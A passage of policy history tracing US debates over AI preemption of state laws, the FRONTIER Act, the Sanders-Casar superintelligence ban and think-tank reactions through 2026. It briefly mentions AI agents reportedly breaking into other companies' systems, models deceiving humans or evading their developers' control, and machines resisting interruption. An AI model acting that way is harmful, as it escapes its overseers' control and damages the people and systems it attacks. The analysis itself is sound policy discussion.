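The "Brussels Effect" is the tendency of global companies to follow European rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. Thierer's "Sacramento Effect" applies the same logic to California. In his September testimony, Thierer (2025) used it against the popular argument that states are laboratories for trying out different policies. He said that if one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone, the other states cannot experiment with lighter ones.

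This is a serious problem for the laboratory argument, but it is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork. To the extent that companies follow California, they face one national standard, which voters in Texas did not choose, rather than fifty conflicting sets of rules. Both problems can exist at once if California sets the rules for frontier models while hiring laws vary from state to state. Congress would then have reason to treat the two subjects separately, which the H.R. 1 clause did not do.

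### The internet and space precedents

Thierer relied on two earlier moratoria, both narrower than they sound in testimony. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. Like the H.R. 1 clause, it forbade states to single out a technology but left room for general laws. Because it covered only tax, states lost some revenue, whereas a ban on enforcing AI safety laws might remove a protection. Congress first passed the tax moratorium for three years, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, so a critic could reasonably expect an AI learning period to become permanent too.

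The phrase "learning period" in space policy comes from the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The act restrains federal regulators, so it fits Thierer's 2024 proposal better than a clause that bound only the states. The restriction covers only the safety of the people aboard, who must sign a form accepting the risk, and the Federal Aviation Administration can still write rules for them after a death or serious injury. The agency also still licenses each launch to protect people on the ground, who are more like the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

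Frazier and Thierer offered other examples of national uniformity, including airlines, medical devices and banking, all industries that federal agencies supervise. They also replied to the charge of "preemption without protection" by pointing out that in the 1990s Congress limited state barriers to telecommunications and online commerce without creating a new regulatory regime in their place. That is a fair answer on taxes and market entry, but it is less reassuring about safety, where Congress has usually preempted the states by setting a federal standard.

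### China before and after DeepSeek

In June 2024 Thierer told the Joint Economic Committee that American developers were, luckily, still in the lead. He said it would have been a "Sputnik moment" if a Chinese company had launched a major generative model first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that competed with leading American ones at a lower reported cost. A week later American stocks lost about $1 trillion, $589 billion of it from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

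That April, Thierer told Obernolte's subcommittee that AI brings economic and military strength and carries the values of the country that makes it. R1, he said, already censored topics on the Communist Party's instructions. He argued that American export controls could not contain Chinese progress and that subsidies would only copy China's methods. The United States therefore had to innovate faster, in his view, which meant removing obstacles such as conflicting state laws. He said China would win if "fear-based policies" slowed American AI.

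The competition is real, and a rule that delayed American models by a year would hurt the country strategically, but R1 is weak evidence that state laws cause such delays. When R1 appeared, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Colorado's law had not taken effect, so China caught up while American states barely regulated frontier models. DeepSeek itself operated under Chinese rules that require companies to register public chatbots with the government and censor them. Thierer also drew the same policy conclusion whether or not America was ahead, so the race had little effect on his position.

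The China argument also brought back talk of existential threats. In 2023 Thierer had complained about people who use the word "existential" too freely. In the DeepSeek testimony he quoted with approval Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, who said China's rise in advanced computing "really is an existential threat".

### The case against the moratorium

State officials objected first to losing their powers. More than 200 state legislators from both parties signed a letter against the clause. In *AI Regulation and Federalism*, written for a research centre at George Washington University, Gundani (2025) counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Local officials often hear complaints about a hiring program or a school's facial recognition system before anyone in Washington does. States had also acted where Congress had not.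 Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook, and Tennessee passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

Safety groups objected more specifically that Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI, so blocking the states would leave only voluntary promises. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year suspension was far too long for a technology that could change the world within two. He wanted a national rule requiring developers to publish how they test and control their models. Anthropic would itself have had to follow state laws, so his position went against its immediate commercial interest, though a company that already takes safety measures may also gain when its rivals have to take them.

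Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, disputed the patchwork argument. They wrote that makers of cars, toys and food have long coped with different state rules, and that large AI companies already follow stricter ones in Europe. Thierer had anticipated this objection by quoting a venture capital firm, which said that large companies could afford the lawyers but start-ups could not. That is a good reply for laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses, but a weaker one for frontier safety laws, since most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

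R Street generally argued that existing law already covers the harms. The guide quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". States could also pass new laws if they covered every technology equally. For example, the guide suggested that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination rules "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems were one of the three things the clause barred states from regulating, so even the law R Street offered as a safe example might have been challenged in court.

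Technology-neutral drafting hardly helps with catastrophic risk. A state can write a rule on unfair lending that applies to both a bank's software and its human loan officers. But there is no comparable non-AI product that might help a stranger design a pathogen or escape its operator's control, so a rule about testing for these abilities has to be about AI.

Frazier and Thierer also pointed out that Congress could still pass its own AI law at any time under the clause. But state laws are one of the main reasons companies ask Congress for a national standard, so a ten-year freeze on those laws would have given companies much less reason to ask.

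The word "learning" is also a problem. Thierer wrote in 2024 that a moratorium would help officials gain knowledge "by testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". Time does allow people to test predictions about a technology, but a government cannot learn much about a policy that it forbids everyone to try. The freeze would have covered even laws that require accident reports.

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

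The clause's supporters put it in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while opponents can force most other bills to get 60 votes. But the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions that have little to do with the budget. Opponents, including the National Conference of State Legislatures, said a ban on state laws plainly failed that test. Supporters pointed to $500 million of federal spending on AI in the same part of the bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian let it stand, but it failed because it lost the votes it needed.

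Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was an obvious risk, since the clause threatened her state's law on cloned voices. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the period to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but she later withdrew her support. According to Gundani, she warned that the provision could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives, and said Congress should pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking state laws.

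The proposal drew opposition from people who agreed on little else. Conservatives who usually distrusted regulation also distrusted technology companies and disliked Washington overriding the states. Democrats wanted stronger AI rules, and governors of both parties had laws to defend. Supporters, led by groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, could offer these opponents uniformity but no federal protections to replace the state laws, because the moratorium's advantage was that Congress did not have to agree on any.

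Senators were less hostile to the moratorium than the final tally suggests, though. Once the compromise had collapsed, they had no reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose. Cruz himself voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. A vote held a few days earlier might have been fairly close. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute correctly predicted that the moratorium could return with a broader federal framework.

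### Another hearing and an executive order

On September 18, 2025, Thierer testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" He said Congress could try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law, and he described the second option in detail:

- Congress would displace state rules on frontier models and leave their safety to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute.
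- It would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for bias while a system is in development. States could still punish discrimination after it happened.
- A standing working group would help states agree on definitions and settle other conflicts.

The first item was a real change from 2024, when Thierer wanted to block new federal AI bureaucracies. He now said Congress could give CAISI more authority and money, arguing that state officials lack the technical experts and classified information needed to judge the safety of powerful models. That is a good argument for federal control, but only if a government should be checking the safety of these models at all.

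In November Republican leaders tried again. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over after building networks. Cruz had tried to use broadband money in much the same way.

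An order like this cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress can displace one directly, though a court may strike one down. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days. He made much the same point in March 2026, when the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". He did so again in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state laws.

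The pressure may have changed Colorado's law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law, and on May 14, 2026, Polis signed a milder replacement based largely on notices to the public. But Polis had wanted to change the original law since the day he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it in 2025, before the executive order.

### A draft with duties attached

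In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and creating a substantial set of federal duties.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Independent auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether large developers followed their plans and whether the plans were good enough. Fines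 could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

These duties came largely from state laws. Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state laws into "nationwide standards". The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, compared the draft's transparency rules with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The draft's audit requirement went further than SB 53, which does not require audits.

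In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws and ordinary lawsuits would continue. This is close to what Thierer had told the Judiciary subcommittee, when he called the distinction between development and use a good way to divide federal and state responsibilities. However, other people had made similar proposals, and the federal duties are far heavier than anything in his 2024 post. He had wanted to ban new licensing schemes, and the draft would create one, although for auditors rather than developers.

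The draft addressed Blackburn's complaint about offering no protection in exchange, but Roll Call reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Blackburn had meanwhile put forward her own proposal, whose name includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. She evidently did not object to national rules as long as they contained some protection.

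### The FRONTIER Act and the end of 2026

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As the bills added stronger federal duties, they placed fewer limits on the states.

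| | H.R. 1 clause, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Those aimed at AI or automated decisions | Those aimed at developing AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Length | Ten years | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| Federal duties on developers | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | The same, plus continuous outside assessment of the largest developers |
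| Federal power to stop a model | None | None in the summary | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The most striking addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

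The bill is less clear about existing state laws. It would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations", which could be read as sparing laws already in force, but the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, as the clause's targets. Lawyers for California and for the developers could each cite text that supports their side.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won the House in November and will take control in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. If California's did, developers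 would have to comply with both federal and California law, so the "Sacramento Effect" would continue, with federal duties added.

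## The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the government halt a dangerous AI model for up to 90 days at a time. Six weeks later, two left-wing members of Congress proposed permanently banning the most capable AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23. ITIF now faced a bill that included prison sentences, whereas in 2015 it had little to oppose except public discussion of AI risk.

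### The ban, the pause and the new department

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill would ban the development and deployment of AI that meets either definition.

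The bill would also pause the development of other "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said this would not stop all AI and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". After the pause, a developer would have to submit a plan to a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing the result. The department would also monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

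A company that broke these rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors say this is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls as one tool.

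The pause has no fixed length, and it could be long. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, mostly out of existing agencies, and the department opened the following March. Once a department is open, major federal rules often take more than a year to write. The president would choose the head of the new department, so an administration that disliked the pause could end it quickly with weak rules, while one that liked it could prolong it by writing the rules slowly.

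The bill applies the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the developer has to satisfy the government before acting. Andrew Tutt's proposed agency for algorithms, which Castro and McLaughlin criticised in 2019, would have had a similar power over releases, but it would not have permanently banned a whole class of AI.

### The sponsors' reasons

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, mainly argues that the heads of the AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it. As evidence, the sponsors cited recent cases in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. They also said people had used AI to create new viruses, and that it might therefore help someone make a biological weapon.

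The sponsors' best argument draws on the companies' own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them if the technology outran the company's safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" in similar circumstances, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". The sponsors complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

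This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. But each company promised to stop only under certain conditions, and each decides for itself whether those conditions have been met. The natural remedy is an outside regulator that makes this decision and has the power to order a pause. The argument would not justify a permanent ban, because no company had promised to stop permanently.

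Casar added that relying on an industry's voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". American carmakers certify the safety of their own cars, but they do so against government standards, so Casar's point is mostly right.

Some employees of AI companies signed on as supporters. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. These few employees do not speak for their companies, but it is hard to dismiss them as outsiders who dislike technology.

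On September 1 and 2, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, Forkast reported. A day later, Sanders and Casar asked for a cabinet department. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a bill in Britain had the same aim.

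More moderate politicians also proposed legislation on AI that gets out of control. Common Dreams reported that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3. The bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents.

According to Cappelletti, President Trump resisted the increase in government oversight that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all wanted. On September 22 he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would call the technology "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the name caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

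### Which systems the ban would cover

Critics could make the same complaint about the bill's definition without relying on Trump. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans, but the sponsors' summary of the bill counts AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary doesn't specify which humans. Products that companies were already selling in 2026 might qualify if the standard is an average adult, since they can translate, program and pass professional exams, but none would qualify if the standard is the best expert in every field.

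The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The ability to deceive humans includes the ability to bluff at poker, so a regulator would need to define how much deception is too much and in what circumstances.

The sponsors could fix some of this with a higher threshold, much as the EU narrowed its definition of AI before passing the AI Act. But researchers have no agreed test for superintelligence, which is a harder problem. A vague definition is much more serious here than in a law that only requires paperwork, because an engineer could go to prison for 20 years under this bill.

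Some people who take the danger seriously also opposed the bill or withheld support, so opposition to it is poor evidence that someone dismisses the risk. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, rejected a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. He did support an AI agency, and he thought a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, might be necessary. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

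### ITIF's answer and the race with China

ITIF responded on the day of the announcement, almost three weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He granted that advanced AI "presents real questions" but said that many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". He wanted Congress to strengthen safety research, testing and security work while development continued.

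In 2016 ITIF classed extinction by smart machines as a myth. In 2017 Castro told senators that machines with general intelligence would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future. "Speculative" is a weaker word than "myth" because it allows that the speculation might be right. ITIF's remedy has changed less, since Robert Atkinson's 2016 report also asked for more money for safety research.

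Castro said the ban rested largely on "predictions about what AI might become". That is fair for extinction, which nobody can observe in advance, but less fair for loss of control in general, because the sponsors had cited actual break-ins, which his statement didn't mention.

He also argued that China would not stop even if America did. An American ban, he said, would give China a decisive lead while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence after building it.

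| | If its builders can control it | If nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States stops | China gains a decisive lead | The danger probably arrives later, and from China |
| Neither stops | The United States may stay ahead | The danger arrives sooner, whoever gets there first |
| Both stop | Both lose the benefits | Both avoid the danger |

The China argument is very strong in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column the winner gains nothing, so fear of China is a reason to seek an agreement rather than to hurry. Castro's claim that a unilateral ban would do "nothing" also goes too far there. If American companies are ahead, stopping them would delay the danger somewhat, though it would not remove it.

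Sanders answered the objection by pointing to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports a joint limit better than it supports the bill. Under the 1987 treaty, both countries destroyed missiles and accepted inspections by the other side, and neither disarmed before the other had agreed to. The bill would impose the American ban immediately and seek international agreements afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad. A version that took effect only when China accepted the same inspections would meet most of Castro's objection, but it might never take effect.

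### "AI authoritarianism"

The R Street Institute's reply was much angrier. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman called the bill's provisions among the most radical ever proposed in American legislation. They objected to the prison terms, the open-ended pause and the new department, and warned that the bill would harm growth, national security and freedom of speech.

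Democracies already license nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines, so a requirement to get permission is not authoritarian in itself. The charge of authoritarianism is more convincing as a prediction about a permanent ban. As training became more efficient, a government enforcing such a ban would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, and perhaps eventually ordinary offices. Thierer had warned in 2023 that enforcing a global halt would require mass surveillance, and he could now apply that warning to a specific bill.

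Thierer and Thielman also accused Sanders of contradicting himself. Over the summer he had proposed that the public own half of the leading AI companies and that a sovereign wealth fund share out the gains, but a pause would shrink those companies' profits. The tension is real, although a person can consistently want less AI and a public share of whatever remains. Thierer and Thielman also suggested that the true purpose of the bills might be government control for its own sake. They offered little evidence for this, and Sanders had given other reasons at length.

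To show the economic stakes, they cited a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That is about $1.3 trillion a year, so a two-year pause could threaten at most about $2.6 trillion, and only if all the spending stopped. Much of it would continue, because companies would still need data centres to run their existing models. The figure also measures what companies plan to spend, not what the public would lose. Still, investors might well cancel projects if they could not tell when a pause would end, so the cost could be large.

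Thierer and Thielman acknowledged in the article that many of Sanders's ideas "*are* being openly discussed now by pundits, the press, and policymakers", though they found it tempting to dismiss such ideas as too radical to take seriously. They saw this as the start of "a new age of AI radicalism". They conceded that the ideas had become popular, but not that the danger was real. This changes R Street's task, because an institute can ignore a fringe proposal or mock it, as ITIF did with the Luddite Award, but it has to argue against one that legislators might pass.

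The bill was unlikely to pass in 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress. Its supporters had a better chance of changing the debate, since the safety plans and audits in the Obernolte-Trahan draft look moderate compared with a permanent ban.

### The quarrel inside the abundance movement

Two days before the sponsors unveiled the bill, the American Enterprise Institute published James Pethokoukis's *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026). Pethokoukis attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to people across the political spectrum who have "an aversion to the risk and disruption" of a dynamic market economy. He thought it "inevitable" that such people would call for a ban.

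The abundance movement takes its name from *Abundance*, a 2025 book in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argued that American liberals should make it much easier to build homes, railways and clean power. The movement is separate from the Abundance Institute in Salt Lake City, though both want to build more. Pethokoukis names nobody in the summary of his article, but Thompson is a plausible target because he had published a sympathetic essay eleven days earlier about the fears of people who work at AI companies.

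If Thompson was the target, "techno-panic" was a harsh label, because he was doing what critics of techno-panics usually recommend: investigating whether a fear is mistaken. After talking to many people in the industry about AI getting out of control and about models that build better models, he set out to ask whether their fears were justified or reflected "certain misconceptions about AI (and China)".

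Pethokoukis's explanation has a larger problem. If people supported a ban because they disliked disruption in general, they should also dislike new housing, nuclear power and faster drug approval, which are the kinds of things the abundance movement exists to promote. A member of the movement who worries about superintelligence accepts the general case for innovation but thinks one technology is an exception, just as Castro and McLaughlin made an exception for nuclear power in 2019. Pethokoukis's account fits people who oppose most new technology, and Sanders may be closer to that description, but it does not explain the people in the article's title.

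Pethokoukis returned to the subject in October. In *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (2026), he said "AI doomers" had borrowed their script from *Dune*, Frank Herbert's novel about a future in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines. He preferred Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, a story of patience through crisis. Science fiction clearly influences how people imagine AI, but the source of a fear doesn't determine whether it is correct, and *Foundation* is no better as evidence than *Dune*.

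Critics on the left attacked the abundance movement for the opposite reason. In The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argued that it was too friendly to the AI industry. One example was a lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle who later launched a centrist group aligned with the movement. In a reply quoted by the Revolving Door Project, Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the magazine The Argument, wrote that developers were having little trouble building data centres, so they did not need a movement to help them. That was a good answer about motives, but it may not stay true, since by November Thierer was complaining about state and local moratoriums on data centres.

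The Argument is hard to classify. Kelsey Piper doubted in its pages that most people would have much to look forward to, even if AI killed no one and made the world enormously rich. Hanania (2026), in *Humans Were Never in Control*, replied that such critics should "stop demanding the impossible". Their exchange was less about extinction than about whether great wealth would be enough, which no safety test could determine.

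Other pro-innovation groups had divided earlier. In September 2025, Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that superintelligence might well arrive soon, but he thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as better technical defences, which could make ordinary products more reliable as well as reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes faster science, published proposals in 2025 for using AI to repair insecure software and for detecting new pathogens early.

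People like Ball differ from Thierer less in their policies than in what they expect AI to become. Ball and Thierer could both oppose the Sanders-Casar bill. Ball objected to acting too early, so his reasoning would lead him to support stronger measures if the evidence of danger grew. That evidence would not weaken an objection to government control itself in the same way.

### After the November elections

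Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Within two weeks, writers at three of the institutes had said what they expected or wanted from the new majority.

Castro described two possible alliances in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. One would join left-wing populists such as Sanders with right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Both men had appeared at a conference on AI in September. Castro expected this alliance to produce development pauses, moratoriums on data centres, heavy taxes on AI companies and "expansive regulations covering everything from model safety to competition policy". The other would unite pragmatic members of both parties behind faster adoption of AI. He conceded that some of the populists' proposals "may address legitimate concerns".

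Castro's pragmatic agenda includes some safeguards:

- more federal money for research on AI safety
- support for CAISSI, evidently the new name of the federal testing centre CAISI
- rules to make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs
- environmental standards for data centres

This is a large change for ITIF from 2023, when the Center told legislators to hold off on all new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed. But the binding rules on the list concern electricity and the environment, and nothing on the list would require a developer to do anything about a dangerous model. Electricity bills are a shrewd concession because the costs are measurable and voters notice them. In a poll that Cappelletti cited, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year before.

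A pragmatic coalition might well include binding duties for the largest developers in its agenda, a possibility the two paths also leave out. Castro classes broad rules on model safety as populist, but the bipartisan Obernolte-Trahan draft already contained binding duties on model safety, and neither of its sponsors is a populist.

Cato expected the president to limit what Congress could do. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) noted that members wanted heavy regulation but that any law would have to survive a veto. Londono thought this made room for "sensible, light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". Calling any AI regulation sensible is a concession for a libertarian institute, though partly a tactical one, since the alternative might be a heavier law under a later president. On the same day, Cato published *Artificial Intelligence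 Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), which offered the older reassurance that technology has made lives better. A reader who fully accepted that argument would see less need for the new law.

R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) was gloomier. In it, Thierer predicted investigations and subpoenas instead of comprehensive legislation, and more state laws on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. He called the result a "patchwork of fear-based red tape". A year earlier he had told the House Judiciary Committee that Congress could give the federal testing centre more authority and money to address the safety of frontier models. After the elections he wrote about the growing burden of state laws but not about what a federal safety law should contain.

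In the same article, Thielman accepted that Congress might help workers adapt to AI, and suggested using federal workforce money to encourage states to recognise each other's occupational licences. This would remove a rule, so it is consistent with R Street's principles. He also said there was no clear evidence that AI was having "*any* effect" on labour markets, which is a little strong given that Goldman Sachs saw it hurting employment in marketing and graphic design.

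Cato's optimism and Thierer's pessimism depend on what happens if the two sides cannot agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Trump can stop a strict federal law unless many Republicans vote against him. But Democrats can also refuse to pass a lenient one. Without a new federal law preempting the states, California and New York keep their safety laws unless a court strikes them down. Most Democrats could accept that more easily than R Street could, so they have little reason to agree to preemption in exchange for a weak federal law.

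## Which AI risks officials treated as credible, 2015 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2026, officials changed their minds more than once about whether loss of control over advanced AI was a subject for policy. Their views on this risk are a good test of what they believed, because fraud, discrimination and privacy were subjects of law long before AI, and officials already accepted those risks as real. Within two weeks of the November 2026 elections, ITIF's president was asking Congress for more money for AI safety research, but not for binding rules on dangerous models. The White House had taken almost the same position in 2016.

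### The White House report of 2016

The Obama administration asked the public for comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161 responses. That October it published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

The council described the feared outcome fairly, including the possibility of human extinction. It argued that in the near term government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Government should address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund research on the longer-term ones. Officials could accept this argument without deciding whether Nick Bostrom was right.

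In 2016 the argument was close to true, because the people who feared superintelligence were mostly asking for research. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent the White House four research topics, including how to build a machine that doesn't resist interruption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected this and other comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and called the council's report "very promising". But the argument fails once the two sides want different things. A government may want the power to halt a dangerous model if the fears are justified, but that power would be harmful if they are not.

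The council also relied on a forecast by the officials who introduced the report, who thought machines were very unlikely to match broad human intelligence within 20 years. But the report also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The possible warning signs it listed included a robot that could do all of a person's routine housecleaning, a single method that worked in areas where researchers had needed several, and learning that carried over from one task to new ones. Large language models have since gone a long way towards the last two, while household robots still lag. The council wanted government to watch for such milestones but didn't say what government should do when researchers reached them.

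Robert Atkinson's report on AI myths that June was ruder than most of the comments sent to the White House, but its doubts about superintelligence were common among experts. AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery said superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce thought fear of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. One of the more worried comments came from Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

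AAAI's comment, whose concerns and proposals don't depend on superintelligence, has aged best. The society wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering, and it treated loss of control as the same problem engineers face with any autonomous system. It worried that software can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them. It also suggested that government consider limits in some settings.

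### An executive order and a declaration in 2023

President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. Loss of control is not on that list or among the order's eight guiding principles.

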